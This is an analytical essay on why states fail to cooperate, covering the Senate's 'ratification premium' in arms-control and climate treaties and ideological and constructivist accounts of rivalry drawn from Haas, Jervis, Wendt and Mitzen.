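Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue in *The Ratification Premium* that a dovish president could have opened relations with China, contrary to the common view that only a fierce anti-communist like Richard Nixon could have done it, but would have had to give up more to do so. The paper explains this difference by what senators can learn from a president's signature.

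Presidents know more than most senators about whether a rival will comply with a treaty. Suppose the senator with the deciding vote sees a 60 percent chance of compliance and wants at least 75 percent before accepting cuts. A moderately hawkish president would sign only if the secret evidence showed that the rival would comply, so the senator can take the signature as reassurance and vote yes. A strongly dovish president wants to cut the arsenal whatever the rival does. The senator therefore learns nothing from that president's signature on the same treaty with the same rival, still sees a 60 percent chance of compliance, and votes no.

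A dovish president can solve this problem by finding an expert senator, more hawkish than most, who knows the evidence and will vouch for the treaty. This senator will probably think the cuts too deep and ask for something in return, usually more spending on weapons that the treaty does not cover. Kreps and her co-authors call this concession the ratification premium. Other senators can still learn from the endorsement when they know the president made a concession to get it, because an expert who thought the treaty unsafe would have demanded a much larger one.

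The voting record fits the argument fairly well:

| Treaty | President who signed it | Senate vote | Republicans in favour, of those voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Kennedy (Democrat) | 80–19 | 76% |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | 88–2 | 100% |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | No vote | – |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Reagan (Republican) | 93–5 | 91% |
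| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | Clinton (Democrat) | 48–51 | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty (SORT), 2002 | George W. Bush (Republican) | 95–0 | 100% |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 | 33% |

To secure SALT I, which limited missile numbers, Nixon had to promise the Joint Chiefs of Staff a new submarine and the B-1 bomber. But his adviser Henry Kissinger later wrote that the administration was "determined to do" this anyway, so Nixon gave up little by agreeing.

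Seven treaties with different terms cannot prove a theory, and Kennedy's success in 1963 shows that a Democrat could once win most Republicans. Kreps and colleagues expect the premium to rise as the parties move apart, and add that a senator's hawkishness and a wish to deny the other party a victory can affect a vote in the same way. Hawks also have a disadvantage before a treaty reaches the Senate. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) uses a formal model of bargaining and finds that hawks may reject a mutually beneficial deal now because they can credibly threaten to walk away from an agreement and renegotiate after an election.

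### SALT II, the test ban and New START

Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, which set broader limits on long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. Carter had called for the elimination of nuclear weapons in his inaugural address, and his critics took his later cancellation of the B-1 bomber as evidence that he was weak on defence. After the 1978 congressional elections, the White House aide Madeleine Albright had calculated that he would have to win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators to get the treaty ratified.

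Carter's best hope was Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat whose judgement on military matters other senators followed. Nunn had some doubts about verification, but he mainly wanted more defence spending. He and two colleagues asked for real increases of at least 4 to 5 percent, compared with the 3 percent Carter had requested. Carter resisted, partly because inflation was high. Three senators who favoured arms control also warned him against building up weapons the treaty did not cover. In December he announced an increase of about 4 percent.

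By then, events abroad had made the treaty harder to defend. In August, news of a Soviet brigade in Cuba had delayed the Senate's hearings, and in November Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage. The Foreign Relations Committee still approved the treaty by 9 votes to 6. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December, Carter gave up on a vote. The political scientist Dan Caldwell, cited by Kreps and her co-authors, thinks the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in mid- to late August. The failure to ratify did not immediately end restraint, since both countries broadly kept to the treaty's limits until 1986.

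Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, which prohibited all nuclear explosions and provided for 321 monitoring stations and on-site inspections. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to consider the treaty until Clinton submitted two unrelated agreements, one of them the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. For two years Democrats demanded a vote. On 30 September 1999 the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered to hold one within days, and they accepted the next day.

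They did not know that Senator Jon Kyl had already collected 42 Republican pledges to vote no, eight more than he needed. At the hearings that followed, opponents mainly argued that small secret tests might escape detection, and that the United States could not be sure its ageing weapons would work if it never tested them again. The directors of the three weapons laboratories supported the treaty on condition that Congress fully funded a programme to maintain the weapons without testing, but said the programme was not guaranteed to succeed.

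The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present". Only four Republicans supported it. Kimball (2009), in *Learning from the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, blames partisan division, supporters' miscalculations and senators' poor grasp of the issues more than the treaty's contents. The Ashbrook Center's *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control* argues that the treaty failed on its merits, noting that Richard Lugar, a Republican who consistently supported arms control, opposed it.

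Both accounts are partly right. On the day before the vote, 62 senators signed a letter saying they would prefer to delay it. But when Democrats tried to take the treaty off the calendar, a step that needed only a simple majority, they lost 55–45 after Lott withheld his approval. At least 17 senators therefore voted against a delay they had just asked for. Party loyalty explains why the Senate held a vote that most senators didn't want, but not why senators such as Lugar, who wanted the delay, then opposed the treaty itself.

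Barack Obama did win Senate approval for New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. He needed at least nine Republican votes and first sought the support of Kyl, who wanted more money for the nuclear weapons complex. In May 2010 Obama promised $80 billion over ten years. That November the Republicans gained six Senate seats, and Kyl said he did not think the Senate could deal with the treaty before the new members arrived. A Senate staffer said, "The price for New START just went up," according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START*. Obama raised the figure to about $85 billion and gave written assurances that the treaty would not restrict missile defence.

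The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 in December, with 13 Republicans in favour. Kyl, who had done the most to increase the concessions needed for ratification, voted no. The Senate's conditions, printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), included certifications by Obama that he intended to modernize or replace American nuclear bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, and that he would speed up the design of a plutonium laboratory in New Mexico and a uranium plant in Tennessee. Both of Tennessee's senators were Republicans, and both voted for the treaty. This may have been a coincidence, but one would expect it if side payments work best on wavering legislators.

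Side payments also depend on trust, because a president can collect the votes and later change the budget. In 2012, for example, Obama's administration postponed the New Mexico laboratory. Payments that are made can undo some of a treaty's restraint. New START modestly reduced deployed warheads while committing the United States to a new generation of nuclear weapons systems. Some of that modernization was probably inevitable because the existing systems were old, but Obama said he would have preferred to spend less.

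### Kyoto, Montreal and Paris

In July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto to negotiate greenhouse gas cuts, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It stated that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that bound industrialized countries unless developing countries also accepted scheduled commitments in the same period. It also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

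The Kyoto Protocol set emissions targets only for industrialized countries. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate. The Senate's 95–0 vote for the Byrd-Hagel resolution exaggerates the opposition to climate treaties in general, because the resolution was not legally binding and some senators who voted for it, including John Kerry, wanted action on climate change. The vote is still good evidence that Kyoto could not have won the 67 votes needed for ratification.

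Kyoto is an awkward case for Putnam's model because American negotiators accepted a text that the Senate had rejected in advance. They may have hoped to get commitments from developing countries later. Foreign governments and environmental groups would also have blamed them if the talks had collapsed.

The Senate had been much friendlier to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which it approved 83–0 in March 1988. That treaty also gave developing countries easier terms, but they accepted the same controls with a ten-year delay. The main difference for ratification was probably what would happen without a treaty. Putnam argues that win-sets grow when having no agreement is costly. American chemical companies expected their own government to restrict the chemicals anyway, and an international agreement would impose similar limits on their foreign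 competitors. Coal companies and carmakers faced no comparable threat in 1997, so having no climate treaty was cheaper for them. The two-thirds rule applied to both treaties, so it cannot by itself explain why one passed and the other had no chance.

By the 2015 Paris climate conference, American negotiators were designing the agreement so that it would not need Senate approval. The Paris Agreement legally obliges each country to submit a national plan every five years and report its emissions, but not to meet the target in its plan. In the final hours, the American delegation found a clause saying that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets, which would have made the commitment binding. It insisted on "should", and the French hosts made the change as a technical correction.

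The Paris Agreement did not make countries' emissions targets legally binding, which allowed Obama to join without a new Senate vote. His administration argued that the binding duties were mostly procedural and that existing law already covered them, including the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved. The agreement took this form partly because of the Senate and partly because China and India opposed internationally binding targets for themselves.

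A US president who joins an agreement without Senate approval can also leave it without Senate approval. Donald Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Senate approval would not have guaranteed that the United States stayed in. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences by 88 votes to 2, and George W. Bush still withdrew from it in 2002. But a Senate vote requires a president to build support in both parties, which makes a reversal after the next election less likely.

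### Is it distrust at one remove?

Senators who oppose arms treaties often say that the other side will cheat. BASIC's *US Senate approves New START* (2010) reports that leading Republicans questioned whether Russia would comply with that treaty. If such doubts defeat a treaty, the security dilemma explains the defeat, because the senators are acting on distrust between states. By Fearon's test, the cause would not be domestic, since a unified government with the same doubts would also have refused the treaty.

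SALT II is the best case for this view. Between August and December 1979, the treaty's prospects collapsed as American opinion of the Soviet Union changed, even though the treaty's text and the Senate's rules and membership stayed the same. Carter's reputation had made the treaty vulnerable, but the news that damaged it came from abroad.

The other cases fit less well. One way to test a concern about cheating is to ask whether perfect inspection would have satisfied the objector. In the test-ban debate, it would have answered the argument about secret tests but not the one about ageing American warheads. The warhead argument could have persuaded even a unified government, so the test ban does not clearly support the domestic explanation either. Kyoto is a clearer case because the Senate, in the Byrd-Hagel resolution, objected to what developing countries would openly be allowed to do, and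 inspection could not have met that objection.

New START allows a more direct comparison, because the Senate had approved a similar treaty with Russia seven years earlier. That treaty, the Moscow Treaty of 2002, had no verification system of its own. The Senate voted 50–45 against Kerry's proposal to strengthen its verification and compliance provisions, then approved the treaty 95–0. New START included inspections, yet 26 senators opposed it. Sixteen of them had been in the Senate for the earlier vote. Only five senators missed that vote, so at least 11 of the 16 had supported the treaty with weaker verification before opposing the one with stronger verification.

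Some of these senators may have had good reasons to change their minds. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, and the Moscow Treaty could rely on inspections under an older agreement, which expired in December 2009. But with that agreement gone, rejecting New START would leave the United States with no inspections in Russia. A senator worried mainly about Russian cheating should have seen that as a serious drawback.

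The opponents' demands are further evidence. Johnny Isakson, a Republican who voted for New START, named missile defence and modernization as the two contentious points, according to the Congressional Record (2010). Neither would have made it easier to catch Russia cheating. But more weapons can help protect against a country that cheats, so demanding them does not prove that a senator's fear was insincere.

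Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia policy in Obama's White House, thought the problem was partly distrust of the president. He told Kreps that senators would have accepted "trust us" from Bush but did not believe Obama had negotiated the best deal available. In her model, distrust of the president combines with distrust of the rival. A dovish president can easily win ratification if senators are certain that the rival will comply, and a moderately hawkish one can reassure them when they are not. Better inspection would therefore help a dove, but so would a trusted hawk's endorsement, even though it does not change relations between the two states.

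The US Senate can also defeat a treaty when cheating by other states would pose no danger. In 2012 it voted 61 to 38 for a United Nations convention on the rights of disabled people, five votes short of the required two-thirds majority. No rival could have gained a military advantage by breaking the convention.

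## Ideology as the source of rivalry

The explanations so far mostly assume that both governments would gain from restraint, and try to identify what prevents it. Ideological explanations question that assumption, because two governments may clash over what kind of world they want. In that case, neither better inspection nor an easier vote in the Senate will settle the quarrel.

### Why leaders fear other ideologies

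In *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989* (2005), the political scientist Mark Haas argued that leaders find a foreign government more threatening the further its beliefs about how to run a society are from their own. The content of the ideologies matters less than the distance between them, so the leaders of a monarchy and a neighbouring republic should fear each other for much the same reasons.

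One reason ideology can create rivalry is that governments fear subversion at home. If a rival system succeeds abroad, its supporters at home gain confidence and perhaps foreign money. A flourishing republic can therefore alarm a king even if its army is far from his border.

Leaders also tend to assume that people who share their principles will want similar things abroad, and that ideological opponents will eventually turn on them. An ambiguous act therefore looks worse to them when an opponent commits it.

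This can make a large difference even when the evidence is the same. In the earlier example, a rival's arms purchase raised the estimated chance that it was greedy from 20 to 33 percent, because a peaceful rival was 50 percent likely to buy arms out of fear. If the rival is an ideological enemy, the government may find it hard to believe that such a state would be afraid of it. If it thinks a peaceful rival would be only 10 percent likely to buy arms out of fear, the same purchase raises the estimated chance of greed from 20 to 71 percent.

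Haas's main example in later work is the refusal of British and French conservatives in the 1930s to consider an alliance with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. Gause (2017) notes in *Ideologies, Alignments, and Underbalancing in the New Middle East Cold War* that socialists in both countries worried less about the Soviet ideological threat. This is good evidence that ideology mattered, because conservatives and socialists in the same country faced the same German army. But many conservatives also doubted that the Soviet army would be much use after Stalin had shot or imprisoned so many of its officers.

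Gause applied the theory to the Middle East after 2003, when Iran gained influence in Iraq, Syria and Lebanon. If power alone determined alliances, Turkey, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Israel would have allied against Iran, but by 2017 they had not. Turkey backed the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the Saudi monarchy feared and that Egypt's president had ousted in 2013. King Salman, who took the Saudi throne in 2015, feared the Brotherhood less than his predecessor had and sought closer cooperation with Turkey over Syria. The timing suggests that leaders' beliefs mattered, though the advance of the Iranian-backed Huthi movement in Yemen had also made Iran look stronger by then.

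Ordinary people seem to react similarly. *The Ideological Peace* (2026) reports that people feel less threatened by foreign countries that share their left-wing or right-wing views, and are less willing to support sanctions or force against them.

### Goal, lens or justification

People who say that ideology causes rivalry may mean different things. They may mean that a government treats spreading its system as a goal in itself and will make sacrifices to achieve it. In the payoff example, such a government may prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, in which case no amount of trust will help.

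Ideology can also affect how leaders judge the other side. Leaders may want only safety but believe, because of their ideology, that the other side is hostile. They therefore think it is less likely to show restraint. Since this is an estimate, good enough evidence could in principle change their minds.

Ideology may instead be only a justification for rivalry. A leader who wants territory, a larger army or a firmer hold on power can defend those aims by appealing to doctrine, and would find another justification if the doctrine disappeared.

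| Role of ideology | Evidence to look for | What would ease the rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Leaders give up safety or wealth to spread their system | Leaders abandon the goal |
| Lens | Leaders privately interpret ambiguous acts as hostile | Beliefs converge, or the other side shows restraint too costly to dismiss |
| Justification | The policy comes first and the doctrine follows | The interest behind the policy changes |

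### Jervis's verdict on the Cold War

Jervis did not think the security dilemma explained the Cold War, despite his work on the concept. The historian Francis Gavin recalls being stunned by this conclusion in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*.

In his 2001 article, Jervis compared the security dilemma with other explanations. "Orthodox" historians hold that ideology made the Soviet Union expansionist, while the United States would have accepted reasonable settlements over Germany, arms control and the Third World. "Revisionists" hold that American ideology and the needs of American capitalism drove the United States to open the world to its businesses, and that Moscow could have had good relations only by accepting American dominance.

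Jervis thought other countries' reactions counted against the strongest revisionist claims. If American leaders had invented the Soviet threat, Canadian and West European leaders should have been calmer about it, and they don't seem to have been. He warned, however, that the Soviet archives cannot refute what revisionists say about American motives. He also rejected the idea that the two strongest states were bound to be enemies whatever they believed, because they came to dominate the world partly by mobilizing and recruiting allies after the hostility had begun.

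Jervis considered Stalin's outlook and behaviour enough to explain how the Cold War started. Stalin took opportunities to expand in Iran, Turkey and Korea, and held back mainly where he expected strong Western resistance. His letters to his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in 1945 indicate that he thought the British and Americans were hostile at heart and understood only strength. Because the letters were private, they are better evidence than speeches that ideology shaped how he saw other states. But Stalin also saw rivals in his own party as mortal threats, so his personality may explain as much as his Marxism.

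Stalin also needed foreign enemies to justify his position as supreme leader and the Communist Party's control over every part of life. Tension also made it easier to keep Soviet citizens from learning how people lived in the West. Reassurance from Washington could not have removed this need, because a peaceful world would have threatened his power at home. By Fearon's test, this part of the explanation is domestic, because the need for enemies was Stalin's rather than the Soviet state's.

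Stalin's successors were more hopeful about peace but still did not accept the world as it was. At the Vienna summit in June 1961, President Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev could not agree on what the status quo was. Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union objected to attempts to eliminate communism in its own area while trying to eliminate "free systems" in areas associated with the West. He wanted the two countries to compete over ideas without affecting each other's vital interests.

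Khrushchev replied that Moscow was not imposing its system on anyone. He said communism would triumph because history was moving that way, just as capitalism had once challenged feudalism, and nobody could stop the spread of ideas. He added that conflicts would be inevitable if Kennedy meant that communism should exist only in countries that already had it.

Kennedy took the status quo to be roughly the existing map, so he thought a revolution that took a country into the Soviet camp upset it. Khrushchev thought such revolutions were the normal course of history and that American attempts to stop them were the real interference. Each man could have proved his sincerity without bringing the two closer to agreement.

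The State Department's record of Kennedy's meeting with congressional leaders two days after the summit shows that he took the argument seriously. He told them he had answered the comparison with feudalism by pointing out that feudalism's decline had involved many wars. He also thought Khrushchev was partly right that communists were not to blame for every weak government.

Khrushchev may have been performing for Kennedy, but Soviet leaders made similar claims to each other. In January 1967, the Politburo adopted a foreign policy memorandum stating that the further spread of communism could not be prevented. Kennedy made exceptions to his principle of free choice. When Khrushchev asked why Washington condemned the lack of free elections in Cuba but not in Franco's Spain, Kennedy answered that the American interest in Spain was strategic.

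According to Jervis, the United States would gladly have kept the world as it was in 1945, but its officials did not believe this was possible. They thought the Soviet Union was bound to expand and that the loss of one country would encourage attacks on others, so they tried to reduce Soviet influence wherever they could. The effect was hard to distinguish from expansion. Ideology was thus partly a goal for Soviet leaders, while it mainly shaped how American leaders saw the Soviet Union. Jervis concluded that "the root of the conflict at best was a clash of social systems", a deep security dilemma that even the best diplomacy could probably not have ended.

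Jervis allowed that the arms competition might have been different. He argued that once the Soviet Union could reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, by the mid-1960s, leaders on both sides did not seek superiority for political advantage. They feared falling behind, and the political influence of their armed forces reinforced that fear. He thought that new weapons created conflict as well as reflecting it, and that more empathy and ingenuity could have moved the two sides towards restraint. The nuclear arms race, which put everyone else in danger, may therefore have been at least partly a security dilemma, even if the struggle for influence in the Third World was ideological.

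### The Sino-Soviet split

If ideological distance creates fear, governments with the same ideology should get along. The Soviet Union and Communist China signed an alliance in February 1950. Nikita Khrushchev cancelled the delivery of a prototype nuclear weapon to China in 1959 and withdrew Soviet experts the following year. By 1969 the two countries were fighting on their border.

The historian Lorenz Lüthi argues that ideology was the main cause of the Sino-Soviet split. The Chinese and Soviet Communist parties came to disagree about how to develop a socialist economy, whether to condemn Stalin and how far to coexist with the West. On this view, Mao Zedong was becoming more radical while Khrushchev was becoming more pragmatic.

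In Xia, Mastny and colleagues' *The Sino-Soviet Split* (2008), a roundtable on Lüthi's book, Sergey Radchenko disputed this, accepting ideology as the context of the split but not as a cause. In his view, Mao wanted to replace Khrushchev as the leader of world communism and chose radical doctrines because they served that ambition. Mao mocked the atomic bomb as a paper tiger while doing everything he could to get one, and he talked of revolution but carefully avoided a direct clash with the United States.

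Lüthi replied that there is little evidence from the mid-1950s that Mao already wanted to supersede Khrushchev. He also pointed out that when Chinese leaders debated economic policy in 1955, non-communist options did not occur to them. This is stronger evidence that their communist beliefs were genuine than that those beliefs caused the split, because beliefs can limit what leaders consider without being the reason they quarrel. Lüthi agreed with Radchenko that nobody can say exactly where Mao's convictions ended and his calculations began.

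A review published by H-Diplo/ISSF suggests that if Mao had died in 1956, other Chinese leaders would probably have tried to make the alliance with the Soviet Union more equal instead of wrecking it. This is speculation, but if it is right, geography and power cannot fully explain the alliance's collapse, because China would have had the same stronger neighbour under any leader.

Haas's theory is consistent with the Sino-Soviet split if the two leaderships had already grown apart ideologically. But this explanation risks being circular, because quarrelling communist parties will always find doctrines to disagree about. Researchers would need to measure the ideological distance before the quarrel began. Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin in 1956 is a reasonable starting point, but Radchenko thinks Mao defended Stalin mainly because the denunciation threatened Mao's own hold on power.

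Gause proposes that shared principles bring states together only if those principles respect each state's independence. If they call for a single leader, the other governments in the camp will see that leader as a threat. This would also explain why Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser was as harsh with fellow Arab nationalists who would not follow him as with the Arab monarchs. This change to the theory is plausible, but it gives up part of Haas's original argument, because the content of an ideology now matters as well as how far it is from other ideologies.

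### Agreements between ideological enemies

In July 1963, talks between the Soviet and Chinese Communist parties collapsed in Moscow. That month, also in Moscow, Soviet diplomats agreed with the United States and Britain to ban most nuclear tests.

The test-ban talks had earlier stalled over the number of inspections. According to a State Department memorandum, a Soviet contact said Khrushchev was convinced that three inspections and three automatic seismic stations would satisfy Washington, and that Soviet leaders felt tricked when Kennedy refused. The two sides avoided the problem, without having to change their views of capitalism, by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

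Other agreements followed. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967. In May 1972 President Nixon signed SALT I in Moscow, less than three weeks after ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The two countries also worked together against smallpox. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide eradication campaign in 1958 and donated large amounts of vaccine, and an American, D. A. Henderson, led the intensified campaign that began in 1967. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

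Defenders of the ideological explanation can reply that these agreements were narrow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrained other countries, including West Germany, which Moscow had long worried might acquire nuclear weapons. Neither system had anything to lose from ending smallpox. Nixon and Kissinger also kept trying to reduce Soviet influence in the Middle East while they improved relations with Moscow. Haas also accepts that ideological enemies can cooperate. In *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?* (2021), he argues that whether they ally against a shared military threat depends partly on how vulnerable each regime is to ideological change at home, and partly on how their ideologies differ.

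This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the case for ideology, because addressing many global dangers requires only narrow agreements. Governments can limit missiles or vaccinate children without settling how people should live. Ideology is therefore a better explanation of why the Cold War lasted than of why the superpowers did so little about the danger of nuclear war.

Ideology is a stronger explanation when the agreement itself would threaten one side's political system, as arms inspection may have threatened the Soviet Union's. At Vienna, Khrushchev treated American demands for inspection before general disarmament as a pretext for espionage. He had military reasons to protect Soviet secrets, but his government also relied on limiting its citizens' contact with foreigners, which gave it a political reason to keep inspectors out. A closed political system can therefore block inspection,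 the usual remedy for the security dilemma, even if its leaders do not want to spread their beliefs.

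## The constructivist claim that rivalry is socially made

Ideological explanations start from what leaders already believe about an opponent's political system, while constructivists ask how the two states first came to see each other as opponents. They argue that states learn whom to fear, and partly what to want, from how they treat one another.

The American political scientist Alexander Wendt made the best-known case that rivalry is socially made in *Anarchy is what states make of it* (1992). He pointed out that American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, although both are much weaker neighbours of the United States. An analyst who knew only each country's strength and that there was no world government could not tell which of the two was the enemy.

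### A first meeting

Wendt imagines two actors who meet for the first time. Both want to survive and have some ability to do harm, but neither has an inner drive for conquest.

One actor makes a gesture, such as advancing, retreating, brandishing weapons or laying them down, and a second actor has to guess whether it is a threat. Wendt thinks the guess depends on what the second actor can observe, such as the size and direction of the movement, and on what it would have meant by the same gesture. The second actor then responds, and the first has to interpret the response.

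Each exchange shapes what both sides expect from the next. If the early exchanges are hostile, each side prepares for more hostility and so looks more dangerous to the other. After enough repetition, these expectations become roles, and each side thinks of itself as the other's enemy and defines its interests accordingly.

Wendt imagines a visit from aliens. If they arrived with a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, people would treat them as enemies. If they came in one ship with what seemed to be a message of peace, people would be watchful but probably try to reassure them. Humans and aliens would have no common government in either case, so anarchy cannot explain the difference in response.

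A realist would reply that people should assume the worst about the aliens, since a mistake could be fatal. Wendt answers that society would be impossible if everyone acted on the worst possibility instead of the likely one. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because most societies have police and international politics does not. But assuming the worst is also risky, since it can turn a cautious stranger into an enemy.

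*An Ontological Review of Wendt's 'Anarchy Is What States Make of It'*, a student essay published by E-International Relations, repeats Naeem Inayatullah and David Blaney's objection that nobody comes to a first meeting without preconceptions. Every culture already has myths and texts about outsiders. European colonizers, for example, regarded the peoples they conquered as inferior. This objection is a serious problem for Wendt's account of how relations begin, but less of one for the claim that how states later treat each other can change those relations.

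### Enemies, rivals and friends

Once two states distrust each other, Wendt's account looks much like Jervis's spiral. But Wendt argues that interaction changes what states value as well as how much they trust each other, because they come to care about each other's gains and losses. In the payoff example, a hostile act lowered a government's trust in its rival but didn't change how much it valued each outcome.

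Wendt described three kinds of security system. In a competitive system, each state sees another's gain as its own loss. In an individualistic system, states are indifferent to how others do. In a cooperative system, each state treats the security of others as partly its own responsibility. His later book, *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), describes three similar "cultures of anarchy", in which states regard each other as enemies, rivals or friends.

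The payoff example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a rival cares only about its own payoff, while a friend adds half of the other side's payoff to its own and an enemy subtracts that half from its own.

| How each side sees the other | Both restrain themselves | We race alone | Both race | We are caught unarmed | Trust needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | 2 | 3 | 1 | −1.5 | No amount is enough |
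| Rival | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Friend | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 33% |

The weapons and the absence of a world authority are the same in every row. Inspectors could get two rivals to hold back by raising their trust in each other above 67 percent, but this would not work for two enemies, because each would race even if it were certain that the other would not.

Wendt's best evidence that roles shape interests is that strong states leave most weak ones alone. He asks what keeps the United States from conquering the Bahamas, Nigeria from seizing Togo or Australia from occupying Vanuatu. The stronger states have the power, and he thinks the penalties would probably be negligible. He answers that they recognize these countries' right to exist. European states did not recognize such a right in Africa and the Americas, where they conquered and enslaved people. A sceptic could say that the Bahamas aren't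 worth conquering. Wendt replies that the lack of interest comes from recognition, but this makes his claim hard to test, because he can explain any absence of greed in the same way.

Haas, who explains rivalry by ideology, would expect a monarchy and a neighbouring republic to fear each other because of their principles, while Wendt, a constructivist, would expect their fear to depend on how they had behaved towards each other. The two explanations are difficult to separate in the Cold War because Wendt counts the Leninist belief that capitalist and socialist states must come into conflict as part of the Soviet Union's identity.

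### One aggressor among many

Wendt takes seriously the argument that a single aggressive state can force all the others to arm. He accepts that "one predator will best a hundred pacifists", but thinks the damage depends on when the predator appears. If the other states already regard an attack on one as an attack on all, they can defeat it together and go on trusting each other. If they already fear each other, they will struggle to form an alliance and may fall out as soon as the danger has passed.

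The cause of the aggression also matters, because if it comes purely from human nature or domestic politics, other states can only defend themselves until the aggressor collapses or changes from within. Wendt thinks it is more likely that other states' past treatment of the aggressor is partly to blame, in which case reassurance might change its behavior. He suggests Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union as examples. Nazi Germany is an awkward choice, because British attempts to satisfy Hitler in the 1930s failed. A constructivist could say that kinder treatment of Germany in the 1920s would have kept him from power, but nobody can check this.

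### Attachment to a rivalry

Mitzen (2006), in *Ontological Security in World Politics*, gives a reason why states that learned to be enemies may not want to stop, even once the harm is clear. Mitzen starts with individuals, who need a stable sense of who they are as well as physical safety. They cannot plan or act effectively without reliable expectations about what will lead to what. Routines, especially those with other people, supply these expectations, so people become attached even to harmful ones. Mitzen's example is an aspiring actor who waits tables. After ten years the routine has made him a waiter, and he finds it hard to give up.

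Mitzen argues that in a long conflict, a government knows who its enemy is, what a new missile means and how to respond. Peace would bring back deep uncertainty about the other side and the state's own role, so governments may prefer a conflict they know. This reverses the usual account of the security dilemma, in which states want to escape conflict but uncertainty prevents them.

In the payoff example, the comfort of a familiar rivalry would work like the private benefit *b* that arms makers and agencies gain from racing. If that comfort were worth more than 1, states would not show restraint even if they trusted each other completely. But the benefit belongs to the state as a whole, so it would not count as a domestic cause under Fearon's test. Calling it a payoff also simplifies Mitzen's argument, in which routines work because people follow them without weighing the alternatives, so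 a government may fail to notice that peace is available.

The step from people to states is questionable because a state has no single mind to feel anxious. A more modest version requires only officials who have spent their careers preparing for one enemy and don't know how to do anything else. This is plausible, but Allison's account of organizational routines already covers much of it.

Mitzen develops the idea conceptually and uses the Cold War and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians to illustrate it, not to test it. She treats the need for a stable identity as constant, so that need cannot explain why some rivalries end and others last. She explains the difference by whether states repeat their routines rigidly or can reflect on them. She therefore thinks truth commissions and joint panels on Cold War history matter more than they seem to, because they help people examine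 habits they had stopped noticing. Researchers would have to measure this rigidity before a rivalry ended, or they would just be calling the surviving rivalries rigid. Kinnvall and Mitzen (2020), in *Anxiety, fear, and ontological security in world politics*, say that research on ontological security has grown quickly since the early 2000s but seems to have reached an impasse.

David Campbell's *Writing Security* (1992) makes a more radical argument about the United States. Campbell argues that foreign policy continually creates a nation's identity rather than protecting one that is already finished. Officials define the nation by contrasting it with whatever they say threatens it. Campbell accepts that people and weapons can kill, but argues that far more things can kill people than governments treat as dangers to the nation, so somebody has to choose among them. Futerman's comparison of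 the coal plant and the missile illustrates this.

Campbell cites NSC-68, the 1950 policy paper that called for a large American military build-up. NSC-68 stated that the United States would probably pursue one part of its policy, developing a healthy international community, even if there were no Soviet threat. This shows that American aims were not simply a reaction to Moscow. But because the paper distinguished this part from containing the Soviet Union, the passage does not show that Americans needed an enemy.

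Slightly better evidence comes from Wendt, who wrote in 1992 that the United States and the former Soviet Union seemed unsure what their interests were once they could no longer define themselves against each other. Campbell and Mitzen would expect this, though any government would have to rethink its plans after its main problem disappeared.

Campbell's approach also makes it harder to say that anyone has exaggerated a threat, because that requires a measure of the threat that doesn't depend on how people describe it. Such measures sometimes exist, such as the number of intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961, which was four regardless of how Americans saw themselves. Campbell's approach helps explain why Americans found Soviet missiles so alarming, but is less useful for judging whether they counted them correctly.

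### Dangers to everyone

Lewis Jones uses Mitzen's argument to explain why nuclear powers do not disarm. Lewis Jones cites war games about Taiwan in which three of fifteen runs ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties, and concludes that survival cannot be the real reason for keeping the weapons. On this account, states keep them because deterrence has become part of who they are. NATO, for instance, has declared that it will remain a nuclear alliance for as long as nuclear weapons exist.

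This conclusion doesn't follow, because a state may keep a dangerous weapon if it thinks giving it up would be more dangerous. A government that estimated a 1 percent annual risk of nuclear war under deterrence, and a 2 percent risk of a devastating attack if it disarmed, would keep its weapons purely to survive. NATO's declaration may also mean simply that the alliance will not disarm before its rivals do.

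The countries that gave up nuclear weapons fit the identity argument fairly well. South Africa had kept its bombs secret, so they could not have been part of its public image, and Ukraine had only just inherited the weapons on its territory. No state that openly built its defence around its own bomb for decades has given it up. But the security explanation also fits South Africa and Ukraine, because neither was a great power with nuclear rivals to deter.

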